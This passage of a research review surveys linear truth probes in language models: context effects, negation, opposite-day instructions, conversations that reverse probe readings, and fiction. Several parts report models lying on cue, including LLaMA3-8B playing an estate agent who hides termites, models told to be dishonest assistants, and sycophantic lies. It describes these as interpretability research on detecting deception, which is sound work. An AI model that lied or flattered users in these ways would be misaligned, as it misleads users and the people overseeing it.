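| SNLI, no premises in training | 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.31 / 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
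| SNLI, premises in training | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.10 / 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

A probe trained without premises still responded to them. On EntailmentBank, correct answers scored 19 points higher when the prompt affirmed the premises than when it denied them.

Much of this sensitivity is unrelated to relevance. E1 and E2 were near 1, which means that random letters and unrelated sentences moved the probability about as far as the real premise did. Both scores ignore direction, so they don't show whether the irrelevant text moved the probability toward the right answer. Training the probe with premises roughly halved E1 on EntailmentBank. Using a larger model did not fix the problem, as the matching probe on Llama2-13B, trained without premises, had an E1 of 1.80 and an E2 of 1.45.

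Schouten and colleagues also looked for a layer where a probe tracks P(H) alone, but found none where a probe both beat chance and was unaffected by the premises. This result applies to these probes rather than to the models, since neither training set included denied premises and a probe trained on crossed data might find a cleaner direction.

The two data sets give opposite results on whether the model relies on the text or on its memory. On EntailmentBank, E3 is small and E4 is above 1, so calling a well-known fact incorrect removed most of its effect, which suggests that the model relies on the text. On SNLI, after training with premises, a caption that the prompt called incorrect supported the hypothesis almost as much as one it called correct. By the definition of E4, the model is relying on its own belief about the caption, but it has no belief about a picture it never saw. More likely,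 the probe responds to the content that the caption and hypothesis share, whether the caption is called correct or incorrect. An "incorrect" caption may also be wrong only in some detail, so the children could still be wet.

Instruction tuning seems to make models rely more on the text, though this comes from comparing only one pair of models. In its later layers, the instruction-tuned OLMo leaned further towards E4 errors than the original model, meaning that it mattered more whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise. In dialogue, the preceding text includes the model's own answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that the readings of a probe fitted at the first turn, then frozen, moved with the answer that Qwen2.5-7B kept after the user spoke again. Whole conversations can reverse a probe's readings, as a later section describes.

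### Moving the premise instead of rewriting it

Schouten and colleagues tested whether the truth direction plays any part in how Llama2-13B connects premise and hypothesis by changing the model's activations while keeping the text the same. For premises labelled correct in the prompt, they shifted the activations in layers 8 to 14 towards "false" at the word "correct" and the full stop after it. The size of the shift was the distance between the average activations for true and false statements. They then applied the same probe to the hypothesis.

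Right answers became less probable and wrong answers more probable, as expected if the model now treated the premises as less true. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points in the probability of right answers. The logistic-regression direction had a smaller effect than the difference-of-means direction, consistent with Marks and Tegmark's steering results.

Attention might have copied part of the added vector from the premise to the hypothesis, but copying alone would probably push both kinds of answer the same way, and they moved in opposite directions. Ten points is modest compared with the 32 that separate affirmed from denied premises for the premise-trained probe on the smaller Llama2, so the direction is probably one of several ways the premise affects the probe's reading of the hypothesis. The experiment also measured only another probe reading, not the model's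 answer.

### Context turns the truth vector

A probe with fixed weights registers only movement along its own direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* asks whether that direction stays put when a relevant passage comes first. It covers four instruction-tuned models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, with statements about borders, politics, science, films and company lobbying. A prompt told the model to support or refute each statement, with or without the passage. Subtracting the activations for the false answer from those for the true one gives a truth vector for each statement. With v for the vector without the passage and v′ for the vector with it, the two measures are

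cos θ = (v′·v) / (|v′| |v|)

relative magnitude = |v′|² / |v|²

Here θ is the angle by which the passage turns the vector, and the relative magnitude shows whether true and false move further apart.

In early layers the two vectors were almost at right angles. The angle between them then fell sharply, though never to zero, and reached its minimum near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B and around layers 20 to 25 in the smaller models. After that it stayed level or rose again.

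Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the direction turns by θ = 60 degrees and the relative magnitude is 1.2. The new vector is √1.2 ≈ 1.10 times as long as the old one, but the separation along the old direction is only 1.10 × cos 60° = 0.55 times what it was. A frozen probe would still rank true sentences above false ones, with about half the margin. The ranking would reverse only if the angle passed 90 degrees.

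Passages that contradict what a model has likely memorized turned the vector further than passages that agree with it. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradicting passages turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant text did, depending on the kind of irrelevant text. Agreeing passages turned it anywhere from 10 degrees less to 2 degrees further than irrelevant text did. The order was the same in the other three models, but the gaps were smaller. In Llama, the vector was longer after agreeing passages than after contradicting ones, with relative magnitudes of 1.34 and 1.20, while in Mistral neither kind of passage changed its length much.

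Neither the angle nor the relative magnitude depends on which answer is true. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement changes the sign of both v and v′, which leaves the two values unchanged. They describe how a passage changes the contrast between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. Which answer is true matters only when the vectors are averaged across statements with different right answers, as in a steering test in the same paper. Adding the averaged direction switched the answer in nearly every test prompt for most models and data sets, though for Qwen3-4B the rate fell as low as 11% on the set with contradicting passages.

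*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that instructing a model to judge whether a statement is correct also changes the direction that a probe finds. The instruction adds no facts, so a change in direction does not necessarily mean that the model has accepted new information.

### Probes from bare facts, tested in context

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on isolated facts do rather well inside longer prompts, despite the effects of context described above. They trained probes on simple statements and tested them on Llama-3.1-8B with exam questions from 57 subjects. Each question followed five worked examples, which either all had correct answers or had wrong answers in the last three. The results were nearly identical in both conditions. They take this to mean that the probe judges the final question and answer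 and treats the rest as context.

This result is compatible with the sensitivity to irrelevant premises. Both conditions put five examples before the question, so the comparison shows only that the examples' correctness made little difference. Adding examples did change the results, generally for the better. A probe's scores can also shift by several points on individual items and still rank most right answers above wrong ones.

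Bao and colleagues then turned to answers that depend on a supplied passage. They separate factual truth from faithfulness to the context, since an answer that repeats a passage's error is faithful but false. The probes carried over to science questions, yes-no questions and summaries of news articles. However, the question passages come mostly from textbooks and encyclopedias, so almost none of them contradict the facts. The summaries test faithfulness better, because the model may not know the events. But people wrote the true summaries and machines wrote the false ones, so a probe could do well by telling the two styles apart.

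### True sentences keep company with true ones

Why would a truth direction respond to neighbouring sentences at all? The toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues gives a reason. Each of its training sequences contains two facts, such as France–Paris and Churchill–British. In a share ρ of the sequences both facts are correct, and in the rest both answers are random. Once the model has seen the first fact, it can work out whether to rely on memory for the second. With very many possible answers, the amount of prediction error this saves is

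H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

Knowing whether a sequence is true provides one bit of information on average when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. The truth direction still emerged at 99%, but not when the researchers trained all the weights on true sequences only.

The mechanism works through vector length. Attention combines the vectors for a subject and its stated attribute, and training arranges them so that they largely cancel when they match. A mismatch leaves a bigger remainder. Normalisation then rescales the whole vector to a standard length. After a true fact the remainder is small, so the evidence for the next answer takes up a larger share of the vector, and the prediction is sharper than the flatter one after a false fact. True and false sequences become linearly separable only after this rescaling, so in the toy model the truth direction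 appears at the same step that adjusts the model's confidence.

It is less certain whether falsehoods cluster in ordinary text. In a corpus of annotated articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But an event gets this label when the article presents it as not having happened, even if the article is correct.

The test on a full-sized model is more convincing. The prompts had three sentences about people's languages. When the first two were false, Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer in the third a probability 4.55 times lower than when they were true. Adding the truth direction at layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues present their toy mechanism as one way a truth direction could arise, and don't expect large models to use exactly the same one.

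If this account is right, the truth direction should represent an estimate of how reliable the text has been so far, as well as whether the current sentence is true. Unrelated earlier sentences should therefore affect the probe's output, and the E2 scores suggest that they do. The effect of random letters needs another explanation, since gibberish is neither true nor false.

The account also suggests an explanation of the EntailmentBank results that doesn't require the model to infer anything from the premises. True premises would mark the text as reliable, so the model would rely more on what it remembers, and the probe would separate right and wrong answers more widely. Denying well-known facts would mark the text as unreliable and reduce the separation. Both changes match the table. The intervention can't rule this explanation out, because pushing the premises towards "false" would have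 the same effect as denying them. SNLI is harder to explain this way, because the model has no memory of the picture to rely on. Some hypotheses reveal their labels even without the caption, but the responses to captions suggest that the model uses the captions' content.

Affirming a false premise would distinguish the two explanations. If a prompt calls "New York is in the southern hemisphere" correct, a model that draws the inference should shift towards June. A model that only treats the text as less reliable should become less confident in December without favouring June. The EntailmentBank test has no such items because all the premises it affirms or denies are true.

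Predicting a story takes more than the toy model can do. In the toy model, false answers are random, so the best response to a false fact is to spread the probability over every possible answer. But the falsehoods in a novel are consistent. If the Earth has two moons on page one, it will probably have two on page ninety, and a model that had only learned to treat the book as unreliable would have no basis for predicting that.

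## Negation, opposite-day instructions and conversations that reverse the truth direction

Adding "not" to a sentence can make a truth probe fail. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which are small neural networks, for a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They trained each probe on several topics, such as animals, cities and companies, and tested it on another. A probe reading the last layer classified 82.6% of scientific statements correctly, but its accuracy fell to 40.8% on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes reading two slightly earlier layers classified 37.3% of the negated statements correctly.

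More training data helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative scientific statements and 550 negated statements from the company data to the training set. Accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose to between 52.6% and 60.1%, even though the probes had been trained on the affirmative version of every test sentence.

Contrast-consistent search, which learns a probe without labels, did no better when the pairs were a sentence and its negation, with accuracy between 50% and 57%. The probe had learned to detect negation, since in the last layer it gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although only about half of each group was true.

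Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe could track instead of truth on ordinary data, including "true and contains no negation" and "believed by person X". But an accuracy of 37% would be odd for a probe that tracked any of these, because it is worse than guessing and far from the 0% of a complete reversal.

### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain such failures with two directions. One points from false to true for every sentence. The other points from false to true for affirmative sentences and from true to false for negated ones. They approximate the activation a of a statement as

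a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive one.

For example, if μ is zero, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2), then a difference-of-means probe trained on the two affirmative sentences has the direction (1, 2). A probe trained on all four sentences has the direction (1, 0).

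| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score, affirmative-only probe | Score, probe from all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Uno" means "one" | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| "Dos" means "enemy" | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| "Dos" does not mean "enemy" | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| "Uno" does not mean "one" | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative-only probe misclassifies both negated sentences. It gives a true negated sentence a score of |t_G|² − |t_P|², by the same algebra that determined which label a probe matched in Lu's data.

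The probe reverses on negated sentences if t_P is longer than t_G, and still works on them if t_G is longer. If the two are about equally long, the scores are close to zero and noise determines many of the classifications, which would produce accuracies like 37% or 46%.

Bürger and colleagues fitted t_G and t_P to statements on six topics, using layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. On topics left out of the fitting, t_G classified both affirmative and negated statements well, while t_P misclassified nearly every negated statement. Two dimensions captured more than 60% of the truth-related variation, and adding sentences with "and" or "or" did not reveal a significant third dimension. Comparisons of numbers varied only along t_G, as if the model represented them as neither affirmative nor negated.

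The balance between the two directions changes with depth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that in Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative city statements had AUROCs near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, then recovered in the middle layers. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and after that t_G explained more than t_P. Bürger and colleagues may therefore have measured the model partway through processing negation. On this reading, the model has matched Paris with France at layer 7 but has not yet fully applied the "not".

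Depth can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in the last layers of their model. Training also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested two base models, which are trained only to predict text. It measures how well scores separate true statements from false ones using d′, the difference between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. A negative d′ means that false statements scored higher on average. Probes trained on simple city statements had a d′ of −1.28 on negated ones in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus, although other probes could correctly classify every negated statement in the same models. Apertus's own answers were also reversed, at −0.88, while OLMo 2's were only weakly correct, at 0.80. Further training after the base stage corrected the answers.

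Bürger and colleagues also tested their probe on lies, which involve pretence, unlike these reversals. They used 26 role-play scenarios, each in two versions, one with an incentive to lie and one without. In one scenario, an estate agent who badly needs a sale knows the house has termites, and a buyer asks about bugs. LLaMA3-8B, playing the agent, denied knowing of any. The probe, which relies on t_G, distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 clearly truthful replies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

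The house in the termite example doesn't exist, so the agent's denial is false only within the scenario. The agent's situation also encourages that denial, so a probe that detects it is tracking what is true in the scenario rather than which answer is convenient. However, one of the researchers sorted the replies by hand, and the 95% figure excludes the ambiguous ones.

On a forum, a reader of *Truth is Universal* asked whether the direction t_G is a basic feature of the model or a mixture of features that happens to work on the sentences tested. A mixture could fail if a new condition flipped the sign of one of its features. Bürger replied that the paper could not rule this out, though the direction had kept working across several changes of topic, sentence type and setting.

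### Opposite day

An instruction to answer wrongly is like a "not" that applies to every answer. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models that they were dishonest assistants who must assess statements incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, the share of correct verdicts fell from 97% to 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 98% to 16% in Gemma-2-9B. The instruction had little effect on Mistral-7B, which stayed at 92%.

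Long and colleagues trained probes that could predict the models' verdicts from their activations under honest, neutral and dishonest instructions. They infer that the factual signal survives and that later layers reverse the answer. They may be right, but the probes don't establish this. Each probe was trained on a single instruction, with statements labelled by the model's verdict, so the probe for the dishonest instruction could be detecting either the verdict or the truth.

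In January 2026, a group of researchers published a series of experiments that tests a single direction across different contexts. Most of them use Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. The researchers wrote sets of yes-or-no questions and supplied both answers, so each question appears once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". A logistic-regression probe then gives each answer a factuality score, and the summary measure is

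margin = score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer

This example uses an invented question, "Do chakras store physical memories?", and invented numbers. In some spiritual traditions, chakras are energy centres in the body.

| Context | Score of "No" (factual) | Score of "Yes" (non-factual) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 2.0 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| After a long conversation about chakras | −1.0 | 1.5 | −2.5 |

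A negative margin means that the probe rates the wrong answer as more factual than the right one. Lowering both scores equally doesn't change the margin, which is useful because one of the real conversations shifted every answer's score somewhat towards "non-factual".

In the opposite-day prompt, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Scripted replies then show the model playing along, for instance by agreeing that the Earth is larger than the Sun. After a few turns, the margin became negative for both factual and ethical questions. The same happened in Qwen3 14B, a model from another developer.

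The researchers then refitted the probe on general questions asked with and without the opposite-day prompt. Fitting on this small crossed data set favours a direction that follows the facts rather than the answer the instructions ask for. In effect, they were looking for the equivalent of Bürger and colleagues' t_G, with the opposite-day instruction in place of the word "not".

### Conversations that reverse the direction

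The refitted direction still reversed in ordinary conversation. The researchers gave the model long scripted dialogues, including one about whether it was conscious and another about chakras, in which the replies attributed to it went along with dubious claims. By the end, the margin was negative for questions on the conversation's topic but mostly still positive for general facts. The results were similar for directions fitted with and without the opposite-day data, and fairly stable across the layers where the probe worked.

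The model's own answers changed in the same way. These are the percentages it got right:

| Questions about | No context | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not reported | not reported | 0 |

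The opposite-day instruction disrupted every kind of question, as expected, since it applies to all answers. The conversations mostly affected questions about their own subject, although the chakras dialogue also somewhat reduced the model's accuracy about its own identity. The chakras result is easier to interpret than the machine consciousness result, because the right answers to questions about machine consciousness are open to dispute.

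The chat format is unlikely to be the cause. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied probes trained on plain text to ordinary statements in chat format. The probes still ranked true statements above false ones, with AUROCs of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B.

The direction reversed in much the same way when a different model wrote the whole script as when Gemma generated its own replies. *Not One Belief* cites a related finding that, in a task where two models collaborate through dialogue, one model's assertion can shift the other's linear representation of whether something is true.

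In another script, two copies of the model argue about whether they are conscious, one for and one against. After a few turns, the factuality scores move back and forth depending on which side the model is playing. This is hard to describe as gradual persuasion, because the same text stays in the context while the scores change with the speaker.

Contrast-consistent search was no more robust. The researchers ran it 100 times and kept the 70 probes that got at least 90% of general questions right in an empty prompt. After a conversation, these probes often did worse than chance on questions about the conversation's topic, and often on general questions too.

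Stories had a much weaker effect. In these tests, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model supplied one. After a story about a civilisation living inside the Sun, the scores hardly changed. After one about a conscious language model with the same name as the model under test, they changed somewhat more, but still far less than in the conversations. This gives some support to the idea that models keep fiction apart from fact, though the evidence comes from only two stories. The questions also came after the story had ended, so the experiment doesn't show how the model represents a statement inside it.

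The reversal was stronger in larger models. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed the same changes in a somewhat weaker form, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change, possibly because it is worse at using a long context. Results from Qwen3 14B don't help settle this, because even with no conversation it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly, which is about chance.

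### Steering with opposite effects

If a direction's meaning can change during a conversation, the effect of adding it to the activations may change too. The researchers tested this with another direction, fitted at the last position before the answer, that predicts whether the correct answer is "Yes". In an empty context, adding it made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to every question, as expected. After the chakras conversation, adding it made the model more likely to answer "No" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it made "Yes" more likely, as it did in an empty context.

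So one successful check in a long context doesn't guarantee that an intervention will work in another. The experiment also can't show that the reversed factuality scores cause the wrong answers, because those scores come from positions after the answer, and activations there can't affect it.

### Context as accumulating evidence

Why would a conversation reverse a direction instead of just weakening it? Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a model that fits part of the pattern. They treat the context as evidence about which of two concepts the text belongs to, such as a neutral assistant or a psychopathic character. "Belief" here means how strongly the model favours one concept over the other, which is different from believing a fact. The log-odds of the unusual concept are

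log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of examples in the prompt that fit the concept, and m is the strength of steering towards it. The constant b sets how likely the concept is at the start, a sets how much steering counts, and γ sets how much the examples count. The exponent makes each further example count a little less than the one before.

Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5 (these values are invented). Without steering, the log-odds are then √N − 4, and the sigmoid turns them into a probability.

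| Examples N | Probability without steering | Probability with steering that adds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 36 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The concept becomes the most likely one after 16 examples without steering and after 9 with it. Near these thresholds, a small change in the context or the steering can change the answer.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted this formula to Llama-3.1-8B's yes-or-no answers about statements that a character might make, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. On held-out data, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98. The formula also worked well on a task that resembles opposite day, in which the prompt swaps the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences and the model must learn the new scheme. They fitted the formula to average behaviour and considered only two concepts at a time. Steering had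 no clear effect in one of the other models they tried.

On this account, each turn of the chakras dialogue would be evidence that the speaker is, say, a spiritual adviser. Once that becomes the most likely speaker, the answers about chakras change. Answers about general facts stay the same because a spiritual adviser and an ordinary assistant would agree about them. This would also explain how the truth direction can end up fully reversed even though no single message reverses it.

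The formula fits the steering results less well. It has steering add the same amount, a·m, whatever the context, so steering can't push one way in an empty prompt and the other way after a conversation. Under the formula, evidence for the two sides of the argument about consciousness should also partly cancel out as it accumulates, but the scores kept swinging. The formula could fit these swings if the concept were "which side is speaking now", but it would then describe a role that changes with each turn.

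### What the reversal might mean

A reversed truth direction has at least three possible explanations. The direction may track the answer the context calls for, it may track the role the model is playing, or the model may now treat different things as true.

The reversed scores came with wrong answers, which fits the idea that the direction follows the answer called for. Jayabahu's game shows how easily this can happen when a probe's training data never separates that answer from the truth. But the opposite-day refit did separate them, and the direction still reversed. This counts against the simplest version of the idea, though a direction that holds under one explicit instruction may still reverse under the subtler influence of a long conversation. The forum reader feared the same failure for t_G, in which a new condition flips the sign.

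The researchers favour the role explanation. It accounts for the swings during the argument, and for why replaying another model's script works as well as letting the model speak. It also fits the stories, since a model that has just written one is no longer narrating when the user asks a question. But the stories also fit the called-for-answer explanation, because a factual question after a story calls for a factual answer. Merely assigning the model a role is evidently not enough, because persona prompts, which a later section covers, barely change the output of truth probes.

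The most worrying possibility is that the model's assessment of what is true has changed, but the evidence for this is weaker. Getting every chakras question wrong is consistent with the model having come to treat the claims as true, and would be expected if it had. However, this apparent assessment switches whenever the speaker changes, so it hardly counts as one. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that a pattern counts as a model's representation of truth only if the model uses it, and nobody has tested whether the model uses the pattern behind the reversed scores from the conversations.

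The researchers add that they studied few conversations and don't know the mechanism, and that asking a question may change the role the model is playing. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* warns that truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. That could also explain the results, because after a long conversation that takes chakras seriously, agreeing with another claim about them is the more coherent reply.

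Another experiment came close to asking the model to step out of its role. The researchers added an exchange to the end of the chakras dialogue in which the user says that the model has been under evaluation and asks it to review its replies, and the model criticises them. The margin on chakras questions rose substantially but did not get back above chance. If the direction depended only on the current role, switching to the role of critic should have restored it completely. Either some of the earlier conversation's effect persists after the role changes, or one exchange is not enough to outweigh the conversation before it.

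## Whether statements about fiction register as true, false or neither

Statements about fiction often don't say that they are about a story. A model may be given "Peter Pan can fly" without the novel, an instruction to pretend or any earlier conversation. On Lewis's account, the speaker has left out "in the story", and the model has to supply it from what it learned in training.

A model's activations could handle such sentences in three ways.

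| Arrangement | What a probe trained on plain facts would do |
|---|---|
| Fiction shares the ordinary truth direction | Score "Peter Pan can fly" above "Peter Pan cannot fly" |
| Fiction has a truth direction of its own | Score the two about equally, although a probe trained on fiction tells them apart |
| Fiction lies in a third region, away from real truths and real falsehoods | Call each sentence true or false, although neither label fits |

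These arrangements can also combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe trained on facts scores real truths at about 5 and real falsehoods at about −5, but scores statements that are true in a story at −1 and statements that are false in it at −3. The probe ranks every true-in-story statement above every false one (an AUROC of 1), yet with a threshold of 0 it classifies them all as false. So testing how a probe ranks fictional statements and testing where their scores fall relative to real truths and falsehoods can give different results for the same model.

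### Five kinds of truth

The broadest ranking test comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Their data set, FLEED, has fictional, logical, empirical, ethical and definitional statements. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the true claims and then altered each one to make it false, and the researchers removed the poor ones. The fictional part has about 600 statements of each kind, such as these:

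| Alteration | True in the story | False in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Changed quantity | Marty McFly traveled to 1955 in a DeLorean time machine | The same, but to the year 3000 |
| Changed detail | Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers | The same, but Tony Stark |

Each statement appeared in Llama 3.3 70B's context as the model's own reply to the request "Please tell me a fact." Logistic-regression probes were trained on the activations at layer 33, averaged over the words of the reply. The probes had AUROCs above 0.95 within each kind of truth and transferred well between all five kinds, including between fiction and fact in both directions. They failed on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its original answer to agree with the user, with an AUROC of only about 0.55.

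Captain America doesn't exist, so outside the story neither "Steve Rogers" nor "Tony Stark" is his real name, and a probe that detected only real-world truth would have no basis for ranking one above the other. The transfer to fiction therefore shows that, for well-known stories, the direction that separates ordinary true statements from false ones also tracks what is true within the story.

Ravfogel and colleagues' explanation for truth directions also fits fiction. On a page about Middle-earth, correct claims about Frodo usually appear with other correct claims, so a model that separates correct from incorrect claims about Middle-earth would predict the page better, as it would with an atlas.

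This result has two limits. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and probe type by how well probes transferred between the FLEED sets, so the scores reflect the setting where the kinds of truth overlap most. Judging statements about famous fiction also relies on recall, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that truth directions were reliable mainly for recalled facts and failed when the model had to work out an intermediate result to judge a statement.

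Plausibility is another possible shortcut here, since "Steve Rogers" is a more likely ending than "Tony Stark". *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) controls for this by including earlier text that makes the wrong answer more likely than the right one. The fictional statements in FLEED have no such control.

### Why right angles mislead

Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all their data sets together, including the sycophantic lies. It did about as well on each set as the best probe trained on a single set. So one direction can work for all of these sets, even though training on one kind of truth doesn't always find it. They propose that models have a spectrum of truth directions, with some that work for every kind of statement, some for a few kinds and some for only one.

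Researchers usually compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. This cosine was close to 0 for most pairs of data sets, including the definitional and empirical ones, even though the definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on the empirical data. A cosine near 0 is therefore weak evidence that two probes detect separate kinds of truth. The activations contain 8,192 numbers but vary mostly along fewer than 100 directions. Weights along the remaining directions hardly affect a probe's scores but largely determine the angle.

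Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it:

similarity = (w₁·Σw₂) / √[(w₁·Σw₁)(w₂·Σw₂)]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two probes' weight vectors, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. In an invented example, each activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers with variances 100 and 1. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. Their Mahalanobis similarity is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98, because both give the same weight to the first number, which varies much more than the second.

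Across pairs of data sets, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in the transferred probe's AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The formula makes this close fit less surprising, because it gives the correlation between two probes' scores on the test statements. One of those probes was trained on the same kind of statement and is almost always right, so any probe whose scores rise and fall with its scores will be too.

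*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares falsehoods that people of a past era believed with falsehoods they didn't believe. Both sets are false in fact and differ only within a frame, like the two names for Captain America. The direction separating the two sets is almost at right angles to the truth direction. If that angle is ordinary for two directions in the model, it is weak evidence that the model represents truth and the era's beliefs separately. Checking whether a probe trained on one distinction also works on the other would be a better test.

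### Erasing one kind of truth

Ying and colleagues tested whether fiction and fact depend only on one common direction, in which case removing it would destroy both. They used LEACE, a method that alters activations just enough that no linear probe can recover a chosen label. They erased the label for one kind of truth at a time and retrained all the probes. Probes for the erased kind fell to chance, while each of the others still worked on its own kind of statement. When probes trained on one remaining kind were applied to another, some still worked and some failed completely. So the kinds of truth overlap, but each has information that isn't needed to detect the others.

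In a second procedure, Ying and colleagues looked for the separate directions. They trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, trained another and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on the logical statements to 100% on the examples of deception about insider trading. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets, including one made up of the definitional, empirical and fictional datasets. Most of the directions they found after that worked for one kind of statement and were near chance on the rest.

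Fiction therefore seems to fit both of the first two arrangements in the table, because it shares directions with ordinary truth and also has some information of its own.

Whether the model uses these directions is a separate matter. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ying and colleagues added them to the activations while the model answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer of the same type)

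Directions specific to one data set raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the correct answer by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suspect that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, because the sycophancy-specific direction lowered the difference even more. These effects are too small to change many answers. The questions were about the real world, so the experiment doesn't show that a fiction direction controls what a model answers about Peter Pan.

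### Statements the model cannot judge

A probe with two labels classifies every statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that this is a mistake, because a model's training may support a statement, support its negation or give too little support to either. Their example of the last case is "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which uses made-up place names.

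They object to two other habits as well. Researchers label statements by the facts, although the model may never have learned them, and read only the last token, although the evidence may sit elsewhere. Their own probe, sAwMIL, works as follows:

1. It takes the activations at every token and searches for the few that carry the signal. It looks only in the part that settles the matter, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia".
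2. It fits three linear probes, which separate true statements from the rest, false ones from the rest, and "neither" from the rest.
3. It turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
4. It uses held-out statements to calibrate these, and returns a set of labels that contains the right one at least a chosen share of the time. A set with two labels signals doubt.

Across 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this probe did better than two-label probes, which often confidently classified the meaningless statements as true or false. This error remained common even after Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let those probes abstain.

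They also found that the "true" and "false" directions were not opposites, and concluded that models don't represent truth and falsehood symmetrically. Part of this follows from adding a third class. If true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" at (0, 1), then truth and falsehood are exact opposites. But the difference of means between true statements and the rest is (1.5, −0.5), and for false statements it is (−1.5, −0.5). The cosine between these is −0.8 instead of −1. The finding is therefore better evidence that "neither" lies off the line between true and false than that models represent truth and falsehood asymmetrically.

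It is hard to define "neither" for statements about fiction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad made sure that the names in their "neither" statements appear in no work of fiction, so the class represents things a model has never read about. Gotham City has no real-world location either, but a model has read a great deal about it.

Models represent whether a name is familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, and found some features that activate almost only on known names and others that activate almost only on unknown ones. Strengthening a "known" feature made a model more likely to invent answers about a made-up athlete. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) distinguished fake names from real ones in six ways, one of which uses only the length of the name's initial vector, before any layer has processed it. A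 probe meant to detect statements that are neither true nor false could therefore be fairly accurate just by detecting unfamiliar names.

### Gotham City and Norminsk

*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared the two cases directly. It added fictional statements on the same three subjects, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" (from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*). An invented counterpart is "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The study also included random vectors with the same average and spread as real activations.

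Their test changes the labels and leaves the activations alone. They first trained the "true" part of sAwMIL to separate real truths from everything else. Then they moved one group, such as the invented names, into the "true" class and trained the probe again. If the model keeps that group well apart from real truths and falsehoods, the new boundary can take it in without disturbing the rest. If not, the boundary has to turn, and some real truths end up on the wrong side. These are the percentages of factually true statements that lost their "true" classification, over 16 models:

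| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
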